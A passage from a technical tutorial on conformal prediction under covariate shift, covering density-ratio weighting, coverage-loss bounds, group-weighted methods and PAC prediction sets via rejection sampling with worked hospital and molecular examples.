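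The diagnostic model's output probabilities are a safe summary if they are well calibrated in both populations, because a given set of probabilities then corresponds to the same distribution of diagnoses in each. A hospital without confirmed diagnoses cannot check this calibration.

### Separate data for fitting the ratio

The coverage proof for weighted conformal prediction assumes that w is a fixed function, applied in the same way to the calibration inputs and the new input. Fitting w to the calibration inputs breaks this symmetry. A flexible classifier can memorise that these inputs came from the source and give them weights that are too small, while fresh source inputs would receive larger ones.

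If the user fits the ratio on inputs outside the calibration set, the estimate is a fixed function during calibration. The coverage guarantee then holds exactly for the distribution whose density is proportional to the source density times the estimated ratio, instead of for the true target Q. Coverage under Q depends on how far Q is from that distribution.

Fitting the density ratio on separate data requires extra source inputs but no extra labels. When inputs are scarce, the user can cross-fit instead. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026), which concerns model evaluation, divides the data into folds and computes the weights in each source fold with a classifier trained on the other folds. In the airfoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues used the calibration inputs both to fit the density ratio and to calibrate, without losing coverage, but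 with only five input variables the classifier had little room to overfit. Kernel mean matching has to use the calibration inputs because it assigns weights directly to them. The analysis in *KMM-CP* therefore holds all inputs fixed and treats only the calibration labels as random.

### KMM-CP on molecular data

*KMM-CP*, a preprint from March 2026, tests kernel mean matching on five drug-discovery data sets, whose yes-or-no labels record whether a molecule causes mutations (AMES), is toxic in laboratory assays (Tox21), crosses the blood–brain barrier (BBB), blocks a potassium channel in the heart (hERG) or inhibits HIV. To create a shift, the researchers encoded the molecules as binary fingerprints and reserved the 15% farthest from the centre of each data set for testing. They trained a graph neural network on most of the rest and calibrated on sets of 305 to 6,169 molecules. They computed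 the weights, limited to 30, from 64 features in the network's last hidden layer and averaged the results over five training runs.

The preprint also introduces a selective version for target inputs that have no counterpart in the source.

1. Give each target input a second variable between 0 and 1, which multiplies its contribution to the target averages.
2. Choose these variables together with the calibration weights to minimise the discrepancy, while keeping their average at 0.5 or more.
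3. Discard the target inputs whose variable is below 0.2.
4. Run ordinary kernel mean matching on the remaining ones, and make predictions only for those.

The table gives coverage at a 90% target. Its last column is the share of test molecules for which the selective version made a prediction.

| Data set | Unweighted | Logistic regression | Kernel mean matching | Selective version | Share kept |
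|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 69.8% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 71.2% |
| Tox21 | 58.6% | 93.1% | 84.7% | 89.2% | 58.3% |
| BBB | 43.9% | 46.7% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 60.1% |
| hERG | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 76.7% |
| HIV | 68.4% | 99.7% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 62.2% |

The preprint's headline result is a 55% reduction in the coverage gap (the average distance between actual and target coverage, over target levels from 50% to 90%) compared with using weights from density estimates on an eight-dimensional projection of the features. That figure is for the selective version, which had to cover only the molecules it kept, while the baseline had to cover all of them. Without selection, the gap falls by 19%, from 0.140 to 0.113. Reducing the dimension made a larger difference, since it lowered the gap for density estimates from 0.242 with all 64 features, about the same as with no weighting, to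 0.140.

At the 90% level, logistic regression came closer to the target than plain kernel mean matching on every data set except BBB, where it recovered almost none of the lost coverage. This comparison understates its problem on HIV, where coverage was 99.7% at every target level from 50% to 95%, as happens when a few high-scoring calibration molecules hold most of the weight and fix the threshold. Kernel mean matching was more consistent but fell short of 90% on all five data sets.

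The design of the shift may explain part of the shortfall. Every test molecule is farther from the centre than every calibration molecule, so the two groups do not overlap in fingerprint distance. They can overlap only in the learned features, and reweighting on those features requires the label distribution given the features to be the same in both groups. The preprint does not test this condition.

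It gives a bound on the coverage error, with one term for the remaining discrepancy and another for the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². At 95% confidence, the second term is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. That is 20 percentage points for an effective sample size of 1,000. For the largest calibration set, it would be 8 points even if all the weights were equal. The bound shows why both terms matter, but it is too loose to certify a 90% target on these data.

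### Checking fitted weights without labels

If w is the true ratio, the source average of w(X)f(X) equals the target average of f(X) for any function f of the input. A user can check a fitted ratio by comparing the two averages on inputs held out from the fitting. Setting f to 1 tests whether the weights average one on held-out source inputs. In the penalised dermatology fit, with weights of 5 and 0.5, images of black patients make up 0.25/0.725, or 34%, of the weighted source images but 50% of the target images, so a user would see that the fitted weights are wrong.

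The effective sample size is also easy to compute. With 1,000 calibration images and the correct dermatology weights, it is about 190. A low value suggests that the threshold may be unstable, but a high value doesn't mean the weights are correct, because equal weights always give the maximum.

An observed match can be due to chance, especially if the user checks again after every new batch of images and stops at the first good result. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, July 2026, preprint) gives a sequential test that allows for these repeated checks.

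1. Fix the weights, a list of functions f₁, …, f_M, and a tolerance for each function before looking at the new target inputs.
2. For each function, compute the weighted source average and form a band around it as wide as the tolerance on either side.
3. After each new target input, update a confidence interval for each function's target average. The intervals must be wide enough that, with probability 1 − δ, all of them contain the true averages at every point in time.
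4. Confirm the weights once every interval lies entirely inside its band.

If the true discrepancy exceeds the tolerance for any function on the list, the probability that the test ever confirms the weights is at most δ. This is because an interval that contains a target average outside the band cannot lie inside the band, so the test can falsely confirm the weights only if one of the intervals misses its target average.

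This protection requires a lot of data. For functions with values between 0 and 1, after k target inputs, the simplest interval in the preprint extends √(log(Mπ²k²/(3δ))/(2k)) on either side of the observed average. With five functions, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.05, confirmation takes about 4,500 target inputs even if the observed averages match exactly.

The weighted source averages are estimates, so the user must narrow the bands to allow for their uncertainty. Choi simulated weights with a true discrepancy of 0.35, a tolerance of 0.25 and 200 source inputs. Widening the bands instead of narrowing them led to false confirmation in 37.6% of 4,000 runs. Narrowing them produced no false confirmations but left the bands empty in 29.7% of runs, which means the source sample was too small to confirm anything at that tolerance.

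The test checks only the functions on the list. In another simulation, with 20 input variables, the weights corrected the means of the first five and left the other fifteen wrong. The test confirmed these weights in every run when the list contained only the first five means, and in none when it contained all twenty. Choi also describes a faster monitor that multiplies the weights of successive target inputs. Growth in the product indicates that the weighted source resembles the target more than the unweighted source does. A correction of half the required strength passed this monitor after a median of six inputs, although the balance test never confirmed it at a tolerance of 0.2.

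The most important functions for conformal prediction give the probability, at each input, that the true label's score is at most a threshold t. If this function has the same average under the weighted source and the target for every t, the scores have the same distribution in both, provided that the label distribution given the input is unchanged. Users can estimate these functions from labeled source data and add them to the list.

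These checks test only the weights, so they cannot detect a change in how inputs are labeled. If doctors at the new clinic diagnose the same images differently, coverage can be far from the target without changing the result of any check.

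## How much coverage is lost when the weights are wrong

With a ratio ŵ(x) estimated on separate data, weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage for a distribution Q̂ whose input density is proportional to ŵ(x) times that of P, with the same distribution of the label given the input. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) bounds the coverage lost when the target is Q instead. The bound was developed for predicting how patients would have fared under a treatment they did not receive, where the shift arises because treated and untreated patients have different inputs, but it applies to any covariate shift.

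Coverage under Q can fall below coverage under Q̂ by at most the total variation distance between Q and Q̂. If ŵ is rescaled to have mean one under P, this distance is half the mean of |ŵ(X) − w(X)| under P. The half arises because w also has mean one under P, so the overestimates and underestimates have equal totals, and the distance counts only one of them.

The result is

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − ½ E_P[ |ŵ(X) − w(X)| ].

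Neither the model nor the score appears in the bound, so it has to allow for the least favourable combination of the two.

### A misjudged mix of two groups

Suppose patients belong to group A or group B, only the mix of the groups changes, and a hospital estimates that 60% of its patients are in group B when 80% are.

| Group | Source share | Target share | Estimated target share | True weight | Estimated weight |
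|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 60% | 4 | 3 |

The mean absolute error of the weights under the source distribution is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. The bound allows a coverage loss of half of this, or 20 percentage points, so a nominal 90% guarantee falls to 70%.

The actual loss depends on how much harder group B is for the model. Suppose the threshold excludes the true label for 2.5% of group A and 15% of group B. Under the estimated mix, the miscoverage is 0.4 × 2.5% + 0.6 × 15% = 10%, as intended. Under the true mix, it is 0.2 × 2.5% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.5%. The hospital loses 2.5 points of coverage, an eighth of what the bound allows. If the threshold excludes the true label for 10% of each group, the miscoverage is 10% under any mix, and the hospital loses no coverage.

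With miscoverage held at 10% under the estimated mix, the worst case is 0% miscoverage in A and 16.7% in B. This gives 13.3% under the true mix, a loss of 3.3 points. A loss of 20 points is impossible here because it would require the sets to miss every label in B and none in A, which would make miscoverage under the estimated mix 60%. In general, switching from Q̂ to Q multiplies the probability of each missed example by w(x)/ŵ(x), so the miscoverage under Q is at most α times the largest value of this ratio, which is 4/3 here, in group B.

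When α is small, this second limit can be much tighter than the first, but it depends on the worst relative error instead of the average error. If ŵ is close to zero for a rare kind of image that occurs at the new clinic, w/ŵ is enormous there and the limit is useless, even though the mean absolute error may hardly change.

### Weight errors unrelated to the scores

When a single threshold applies to every input, coverage under Q depends only on the distribution of the scores under Q. The September 2026 preprint *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* uses this to replace the total variation distance by a smaller quantity,

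Δ = the largest value of | Q(S ≤ t) − Q̂(S ≤ t) | over all thresholds t.

For any t, the difference inside the bars is the source average of w(X) − ŵ(X), counted only over examples with scores of at most t. One can first average the weight error over all examples that have the same score. Errors that cancel within this average have no effect on Δ, which leads to

Δ ≤ ½ E_P | E_P[ w(X) − ŵ(X) | S ] | ≤ ½ E_P | w(X) − ŵ(X) |.

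In the two-group example, 0.8 × 2.5% = 2% of the source examples are in group A and score above the threshold, and 0.2 × 15% = 3% are in group B and score above it. The weight error w − ŵ is −0.25 in A and +1 in B. Above the threshold, the errors add up to 0.02 × (−0.25) + 0.03 × 1 = 0.025, the 2.5-point loss found before. If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, 80% of the source examples at every score belong to A and 20% to B. The mean error at each score is then 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0, so Δ is zero even though the total variation distance is still 20 points.

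The preprint's theorem concerns training-conditional coverage, so it applies to the one calibration sample that a hospital has. For a ratio fitted on separate data, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples, the miscoverage is at most

α + Δ + B̂ √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where B̂ is the largest value of the rescaled ŵ. A larger calibration set shrinks the last term but not Δ. The theorem uses the weighted quantile without the new input's share at infinity. Including that share can only raise coverage, so the limit on miscoverage also holds for the standard method.

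A simulation in the same preprint compares the two distances. It has five input variables. High values of the first are more common in the target than in the source, and label noise increases with that variable, so the shift affects the scores. The largest true weight is 4.07. Each ratio estimate used equal numbers of source and target inputs, all separate from the 2,000 calibration examples.

| Estimator | Inputs per sample | Total variation distance | Δ | Largest estimated weight |
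|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 250 | 5.8 points | 0.3 points | 6.2 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 5.8 points | 0.2 points | 6.5 |
| Logistic regression | 4,000 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | 4.5 |
| Kernel density ratio | 1,000 | 18.9 points | 0.3 points | 36 |

The values of Δ are too small for the simulation to rank reliably. Coverage fell below the 90% target for 45% to 57% of the calibration samples. The true weights give similar results, since they have no training-conditional safety margin either. The kernel density ratio was far from the true ratio, but mostly in directions that did not affect the scores. Its maximum weight was still too large for a PAC guarantee, because the required margin was 19.6 percentage points, more than the entire 10% error allowance.

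This is one artificial design, and logistic regression was the correct model for its ratio. If a classifier misestimates the share of difficult images, its error is correlated with the scores, and Δ can be close to its upper limit.

### Why the loss cannot be computed

Both bounds depend on the true ratio w, so a user who has only the estimate ŵ cannot compute them. The labeled source data cannot show how far ŵ is from w, because they come from P whether the target is Q or Q̂. A procedure that uses only these data and ŵ therefore behaves the same way in both cases.

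Unlabeled target inputs carry information about Q, and the balance checks on held-out inputs use it. Without further assumptions, though, no finite number of inputs is enough. Suppose the input space is continuous and divided into a huge number of cells that are equally likely under Q̂. The cells are grouped in pairs, and a coin toss selects one cell from each pair. Let the true target Q have twice the density of Q̂ in the selected cells and zero density in the others. The total variation distance between Q and Q̂ is then one half.

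If there are so many pairs that two examples almost never fall into the same pair, the target inputs look just like a sample from Q̂. Suppose also that the threshold misses 20% of the labels in the selected cells and none in the others. The calibration data then look as if the threshold missed 10% everywhere. The miscoverage is 10% under Q̂ but 20% under Q, and we can almost never detect the difference from the available data.

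Real targets are not built this way, but the example shows that computing any limit on the coverage loss requires an assumption. One could assume that the ratio or the scores vary smoothly with the input, that the ratio belongs to a parametric family, or that the shift affects only a few known groups. In the two-group case, estimating B's share from 100 target inputs gives a standard error of 4 points, so an error of 20 points would be very unlikely, but there is no comparable check for pixel data.

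With labels from the target, the user could check for lost coverage directly by comparing the target scores with the weighted source scores. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* gives a formal test of this kind, which also detects a change in the relation between inputs and labels. But a small sample is not very informative. With 100 labeled target examples, the usual 95% confidence band for the distribution of their scores extends about 14 percentage points on either side.

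### Weights chosen before seeing the data

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani use weights that the user chooses before seeing the data and that need not estimate a density ratio. Each calibration example gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, such as a lower weight for older records, and the new example gets weight 1. The threshold is the usual weighted quantile, with the new example's share of the total weight placed at infinity. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this fixed-weight conformal prediction.

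Let w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) be the share of example i. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the full data set and its distribution after example i and the new example have traded places. The bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ).

The proof compares the data before and after such an exchange.

1. Call a position extreme if its score is above the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of all n + 1 scores. The extreme positions have a total share of at most α, so a position drawn at random with probabilities equal to the shares is extreme with probability at most α.
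2. Exchange the new example with the example at the drawn position. If the prediction set misses the new label, the drawn position is extreme after the exchange, because it now holds the new score. This step requires that no calibration example weigh more than the new one, since otherwise the exchange could raise the quantile above the threshold.
3. Exchanging example i with the new one changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ. The probability of a miss is therefore at most α plus the sum of the dᵢ weighted by the shares.

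If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most 2TVᵢ − TVᵢ², where TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new example.

Suppose a hospital has 900 old records from a population at distance 0.2 from its current patients, and 100 recent records from the current population. For the old records, dᵢ is at most 0.36. With equal weights, the old records make up 900/1,001 of the total weight, so the bound on coverage loss is 32 percentage points. Giving each old record a weight of 0.05 reduces their share to 45/146 and the bound to 11 points. It also reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 206.

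This result is most useful when some calibration examples are known to be closer to the target than others. It helps little with covariate shift from a single source distribution, because every dᵢ is then the same and reweighting the calibration examples cannot reduce the weighted average of the dᵢ. The unweighted method has a smaller limit in that case, TV(P, Q), since 2TV − TV² is never less than TV. Density-ratio weights avoid the problem by depending on the inputs, but this means they are not fixed in advance, so the theorem does not cover them.

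### Group-weighted conformal prediction

Much stronger results are possible when only the mix of groups changes. In *Group-weighted conformal prediction*, Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) consider K groups with source shares p_k and target shares q_k. They assume that q_k is known, because unlabeled target data are plentiful, but that p_k is unknown. In their example, a study samples students at random within each school, but some schools are more willing to take part than others.

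If group k has n_k calibration examples, each receives the weight q_k/n_k, so the group's weights add up to its target share q_k. The threshold is the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of the scores. The new input adds no weight at infinity, but a group with no calibration examples adds its whole target share there. If these missing groups together make up more than a fraction α of the target, the threshold is infinite. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that, for numerical labels, any method with distribution-free coverage has sets of infinite expected length in that case.

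These weights amount to estimating p_k by n_k/n. The Lei–Candès bound would apply if the user instead estimated p_k from a separate sample of n inputs. With K groups of equal size, each estimate would rest on about n/K inputs and have a relative error of roughly √(K/n), so the bound would allow a coverage loss of that order. With 100 groups and n = 1,000, it would allow a loss of about 13 points, and this would not shrink as n grows if the number of groups grows in proportion.

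When the weights are computed from the calibration set itself, Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that the coverage loss is at most the largest value of q_k/n_k among the observed groups. In the example with 100 equal groups, this bound is half a percentage point even if the smallest group has only two calibration examples. If every source share p_k is at least 8 log(n)/n, the loss is also at most 4B/n, where B is the largest ratio q_k/p_k. For a fixed set of groups, this second bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

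The proof works within groups.

1. Suppose the new example belongs to group k. Its score and the n_k calibration scores of that group are exchangeable.
2. Exchange the new score with one of these calibration scores, both as the score to be covered and in the calculation of the threshold. The probability of coverage stays the same.
3. The exchange moves a weight of only q_k/n_k. If ε is the largest such weight, the new threshold is at least as high as the original weighted quantile at the level 1 − α − ε.
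4. Average over the calibration examples of each group, and over groups in proportion to q_k. By the definition of the quantile, scores with a total weight of at least 1 − α − ε lie at or below this lower quantile, which gives the bound.

The smallest group can determine the loss even when all the others are large. In one construction with an 80% target and five equally weighted groups, the smallest group's scores lie exactly where the threshold falls. If that group has a single calibration example, coverage is 70%. With 50 groups instead of five, it would be 79%. In simulations by Bhattacharyya and Barber, a design with one tiny group lost nearly as much coverage as one in which every group was tiny. They built the design to be as difficult as possible, and expect losses in ordinary problems to depend more on the average group size.

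A small correction restores coverage to at least 1 − α. For a new input from group k, the user takes the weighted quantile at level 1 − α + q_k/n_k. With this correction, the prediction sets become too large when all the groups are small.

None of this protects the hospital that put group B at 60% of its patients. The method takes the target shares as given, so a larger calibration set does not correct the hospital's error in them. With the right target shares and 1,000 calibration examples, about 200 of them from B, the loss of coverage would be at most 0.8/200, or 0.4 percentage points.

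### Fitting the ratio on the calibration inputs

Fitting the ratio on separate data protects against a flexible classifier that memorises the calibration inputs, but a simple model of the ratio can work better when it is fitted on those inputs. Bhattacharyya and Barber compared the options in a simulation with five groups, an 80% coverage target and 100 calibration examples. Weights estimated from 100 separate source inputs tended to give too little coverage. Weights estimated from the calibration set did not, even though both sets of inputs gave equally accurate estimates of each group's share of the source population.

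The difference arises because chance errors in the calibration-based weights cancel chance imbalances in the calibration sample. Suppose that a group makes up 20% of both populations but supplies 24 of the 100 calibration examples. Its calibration-based weight is 0.20/0.24, so it influences the threshold as much as 24 × 0.20/0.24 = 20 examples, which matches its target share. With the true weight of 1, it would count as 24 examples. Weights estimated from a separate sample would not correct this excess either, and would add their own chance error.

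The November 2026 preprint *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* extends this observation to parametric ratio models. It proves that training-conditional coverage can vary less with a ratio fitted partly on the calibration inputs than with the true ratio. In its example, the inputs are normal with variance 1, and their mean is 0 in the source and θ in the target. The ratio's only parameter is then θ, which the user estimates by subtracting the mean of a source sample from the mean of m target inputs.

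Let σ²/n be the approximate variance of coverage with the true ratio. Let γ be the covariance, under the target, between the input and the probability that the score is at or below the threshold. In large samples, the variance of coverage is then

- (σ² + γ²(n/m + n/N))/n if the source mean comes from N separate inputs,
- (σ² + γ²(n/m − 1))/n if it comes from the n calibration inputs.

The second variance is below σ²/n whenever the target sample is larger than the calibration set and γ is not zero. As with groups, this is because when the calibration inputs happen to be too high, the estimate of θ is too low, so the weights favour high inputs less.

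The size of the gain depends on which inputs have high scores. The preprint's formulas give the standard deviations of coverage below for θ = 1, a 90% coverage target, n = N = 1,000, and a very large target sample. The score either rises or falls one for one with the input.

| High scores occur at inputs that are | True ratio | Fitted on calibration inputs | Fitted on separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
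| more common under the target | 2.96 points | 2.90 points | 3.01 points |
| rarer under the target | 0.72 points | 0.46 points | 0.91 points |

The first row is the case where ignoring the shift would lower coverage, and the choice of data hardly matters there. In the second row, the gain from using the calibration inputs is large, but coverage varies little to begin with.

These results are asymptotic and require the parametric family to contain the true ratio. If it does not, the bias Δ remains however the user splits the data. The theory also limits how flexible the model can be, so it does not justify fitting a large neural network on the calibration inputs. The preprint leaves open the problem of deriving a finite-sample PAC guarantee that exploits the lower variance. Corrections that also use a model of the scores are among the methods for cases where the estimated ratio is untrustworthy.

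### A bootstrap that refits the weights

A user who wants a safety margin for a single calibration sample can estimate the variability of coverage with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data with replacement. Computing the weights once and resampling only the weighted calibration scores reproduces the variance for the true ratio, σ²/n, but leaves out the effect of estimating the ratio.

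In the second row of the table, a margin from this bootstrap with δ = 5% would fail for about 9.6% of calibration samples if the ratio were estimated from separate inputs. If the ratio were estimated from the calibration inputs, the margin would fail for only about 0.5%, so the sets would be larger than necessary. In the first row, both failure rates would be close to 5%.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* proves that the following version has the right variance in both cases.

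1. Draw n calibration examples with replacement, keeping each input together with its score. Resample the unlabeled target inputs separately, along with any additional source inputs used to fit the ratio.
2. Refit the ratio on the resampled inputs and compute new weights.
3. Find the weighted share of the resampled scores at or below the original threshold, and subtract the corresponding share in the original data.
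4. Repeat these steps many times and take the (1 − δ)-quantile of the differences.
5. Add this quantile to 1 − α, and use the weighted quantile of the original scores at the higher level as the threshold.

Keeping inputs and scores together in the first step preserves the dependence between the fitted weights and the scores. This dependence lowers the variance when the calibration inputs are used in the fit. If the ratio model is correct, the probability that miscoverage exceeds α then tends to δ as the samples grow.

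## PAC prediction sets by rejection sampling with intervals for the weights

Park and colleagues (2021) construct prediction sets for covariate shift that, unlike the bootstrap margin, have a finite-sample guarantee. Their method allows for errors in the estimated ratio by giving each weight an interval instead of a single value. It builds on the binomial counting rule for PAC prediction sets without a shift.

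### Counting misses without a shift

Call a calibration example a miss if its score is above the threshold. Let k be the largest whole number for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ.

The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer misses among n examples when the true miscoverage is α. The user takes the smallest threshold that gives at most k misses. For n = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k is 177, while a true miscoverage of 10% would produce 200 misses on average.

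*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) proved that the guarantee holds even though the user chooses this threshold by looking at the same examples that certify it. A higher threshold gives larger sets at every input. Let t* be the threshold with a true miscoverage of exactly α, ignoring ties. If the chosen threshold has a miscoverage above α, it lies below t*, so there are at most as many misses at t* as at the chosen threshold, and therefore at most k. Because t* does not depend on the calibration data, the probability of k or fewer misses there is at most δ, so the chosen threshold's miscoverage exceeds α with probability at most δ.

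The same paper compares this rule with a general bound from learning theory, based on the VC dimension, which holds for all thresholds at once. That bound requires the observed miss rate to be below α by √((log(2n) + 1 + log(4/δ))/n). In the example this is 8.3 percentage points, so the bound allows only 34 misses instead of 177. In an ImageNet experiment with 20,000 validation images, α = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, no threshold met the general bound's requirement, while the binomial rule allows about 140 misses.

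Equivalently, the user can state the rule with the Clopper–Pearson limit, an upper confidence limit on the error rate, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced in 1934. Given j misses among n examples, the limit is the smallest error rate at which j or fewer misses would have probability at most δ. The true error rate exceeds it with probability at most δ. The limit is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. The user picks the smallest threshold whose limit is at most α. With 200 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 9.5% for 12 misses and just over 10% for 13. With fewer than 29 examples, the limit is above 10% even if there are no misses, and the only valid set contains every label.

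### Thinning the calibration set when the weights are known

Under covariate shift, a prediction set's misses on source examples no longer measure its error on the target distribution. Rejection sampling turns the source examples into a smaller sample from the target.

1. For each calibration example, draw a random number Vᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the example if Vᵢ ≤ w(Xᵢ)/B, and discard it otherwise.
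3. Apply the counting rule to the N examples that remain.

Rejection sampling keeps an input x, drawn from the source density p(x), with probability w(x)/B. The kept inputs therefore have density proportional to p(x)w(x), which is the target density. Since w averages one under P, each example is kept with overall probability 1/B, and about n/B examples remain. Whether an example is kept doesn't depend on its label, so under covariate shift the kept labels are distributed as they would be in the target. Given the number N of kept examples, they are N independent draws from Q, so the counting rule has its usual guarantee for each value of N.

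In the dermatology example, where the share of black patients rises from 5% to 50%, B is 10. Of 2,000 calibration images, about 100 show black patients, and the procedure keeps all of them. It keeps each of the 1,900 images of white patients with probability 0.053, so about 100 of these remain. This leaves about 200 images with the new clinic's mix of patients.

At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule permits 12 misses in 200 examples, or 6%. With no shift, it permits 177 in 2,000, or 8.9%. The rate is lower for the smaller sample because it needs a wider safety margin. N, the number of examples that survive rejection sampling, is random, with a standard deviation of about 13. The rule permits 11 misses if 180 examples survive and 14 if 220 survive.

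B depends on the input with the largest weight, however rare it is. The preprint *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. The target-to-source ratio is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. Rejection sampling then discards 95% of the calibration set, although the shift affects only 1% of the target. The same preprint develops a deterministic alternative that keeps every example with its weight.

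Two analysts with the same data and the same weights obtain different prediction sets because they draw different random numbers. The failure probability δ covers both this randomness and that of the calibration sample, provided that the analyst draws the numbers only once. Someone who repeats the draw 20 times and keeps the smallest sets loses the guarantee, because the smallest sets tend to come from the draws that discarded the most misses. An analyst can avoid this selection by fixing the random seed in advance.

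### The conservative α/B rule

There is a simpler way to get a PAC guarantee from the bound B alone, and Park and colleagues use it as a baseline. The target miscoverage at a threshold t is the source average of w(X), counted only over misses. Since w never exceeds B,

Q(S > t) ≤ B × P(S > t).

A source miscoverage of at most α/B is therefore enough. The user applies the counting rule to the full calibration set with α/B in place of α. This rule requires neither a random draw nor the weights of individual examples.

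For n = 2,000 and B = 10, the tolerated source miscoverage is 1%, and the rule permits 12 misses among the 2,000 examples.

| Method | Examples counted | Misses permitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2,000 | 177 | 8.85% |
| Rejection sampling, B = 10 | about 200 | 12 | 6% |
| α/B rule, B = 10 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |

Both methods for covariate shift allow 12 misses, but they count them differently. Rejection sampling counts a miss only if the example survives, which happens with probability w/B, where w is the example's weight. The α/B rule counts every miss, as if each had the largest possible weight, B.

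Suppose that at some threshold the sets miss 5 of the 100 images of black patients and 38 of the 1,900 images of white patients. Under the α/B rule, 43 misses are too many, so the threshold fails. Rejection sampling keeps all 5 misses in the first group and about 2 of the 38 in the second, which leaves about 7 misses among 200 examples, well within the permitted 12. With the α/B rule, the user would have to raise the threshold much further and include many more labels.

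### Intervals for estimated weights

Neither rule applies directly when w is estimated. If the weights for difficult inputs are underestimated, rejection sampling removes too many misses from the sample, and the Clopper–Pearson limit is too low. Park and colleagues therefore replace each weight with an interval, computed in bins, that contains the true weight with high probability.

1. Train a source-versus-target classifier on training inputs and convert its probabilities to preliminary weights.
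2. Divide the inputs into K bins by their preliminary weight, so that each bin holds inputs with similar weights.
3. Count the share of source calibration inputs and the share of unlabeled target inputs that fall into each bin.
4. Put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each of these 2K shares.
5. For the lower end of a bin's weight, divide the lowest plausible target share by the highest plausible source share. For the upper end, do the reverse.

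The classifier only defines the bins, so its probabilities don't need to be well calibrated. If a bin holds 10% of the source inputs and 50% of the target inputs, the weight estimated from the counts is about 5, even if the classifier's probabilities give weights around 40.

The counts give only the average ratio in each bin, but rejection sampling needs the ratio at each input. Park and colleagues therefore assume that both densities are nearly constant within each bin. A smoothness constant, here called κ, limits how much they can vary. Before dividing, the method adds κ to every upper limit for a share and subtracts it from every lower limit.

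For the dermatology example, suppose that the hospital has 2,000 unlabeled images of its own patients, and 1,000 of them show black patients. The two groups can serve as the bins, and κ can be zero because the ratio is constant within each group. Half of δ = 0.05 goes to the intervals, divided equally among the four shares. The source share of black patients then lies between 3.8% and 6.5%, and the target share between 46.9% and 53.1%. This puts the weight of their images between 7.2 and 14.1, while the true value is 10. For white patients, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.57. B therefore has to rise from 10 to 14.1.

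Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 images in the smaller source group, so more unlabeled source images would help, if the hospital could obtain them, but more unlabeled target images would make little difference.

### The worst case within the intervals

The intervals allow infinitely many combinations of weights, and the surviving sample depends on the combination. The method must use the combination with the highest Clopper–Pearson limit. It can find this combination without a search because the random numbers Vᵢ are fixed and changing one weight can only add or remove that weight's example.

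Increasing an example's weight can add the example to the sample but never remove it. If the prediction set misses the example's label, adding the example increases both the number of misses and the sample size by one, which raises the limit or leaves it the same. If the set contains the label, adding the example increases only the sample size, which cannot raise the limit. The worst case therefore gives every missed example the upper end of its interval and every covered example the lower end.

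An example's weight thus depends on the threshold being tested. The user goes through the thresholds from the largest sets to the smallest, reassigns the weights at each one, and stops when the limit exceeds α.

Applied to the threshold from before, with 5 and 38 misses, this gives the following numbers.

| Images | Number | Weight used | Chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
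| Black patients, missed | 5 | 14.1 | 100% | 5 |
| Black patients, covered | 95 | 7.2 | 51% | 49 |
| White patients, missed | 38 | 0.57 | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| White patients, covered | 1,862 | 0.49 | 3.5% | 64 |

About 6.5 misses remain among 120 examples, a rate of 5.4%, compared with 3.5% under the true weights. With 120 examples and the other half of δ, the rule allows at most 5 misses. A threshold that passed easily with known weights will therefore usually fail, so the hospital has to use larger sets.

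Half of δ covers the chance that some true weight lies outside its interval, and the other half covers the chance that the threshold computed from known weights fails. If all the true weights lie in their intervals, the worst-case limit is at least as high as the limit under the true weights, so the chosen threshold is at least as high as the one that known weights would give. Each failure has probability at most δ/2, so the total is at most δ. Because the argument only adds the two probabilities, the same calibration inputs can supply both the bin counts and the threshold. Splitting δ has little effect, lowering the permitted number of misses from 12 to 11 with 200 survivors. In the example, the width of the intervals has a much larger effect.

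The worst case is also more pessimistic than necessary. A true density ratio averages one under the source distribution, but the weights in the table average only 0.84. Park and colleagues note that limiting the sum of the weights could exclude such combinations, but they did not impose this limit because it would make the maximum difficult to compute exactly.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts the same strategy to a change in how often each label occurs. Each label then has a single weight, so one has only finitely many weights to bound and doesn't need to divide the inputs into bins. The preprint *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives a tighter region for these weights, which gives smaller prediction sets with the same guarantee.

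### A limit on the classifier's own error

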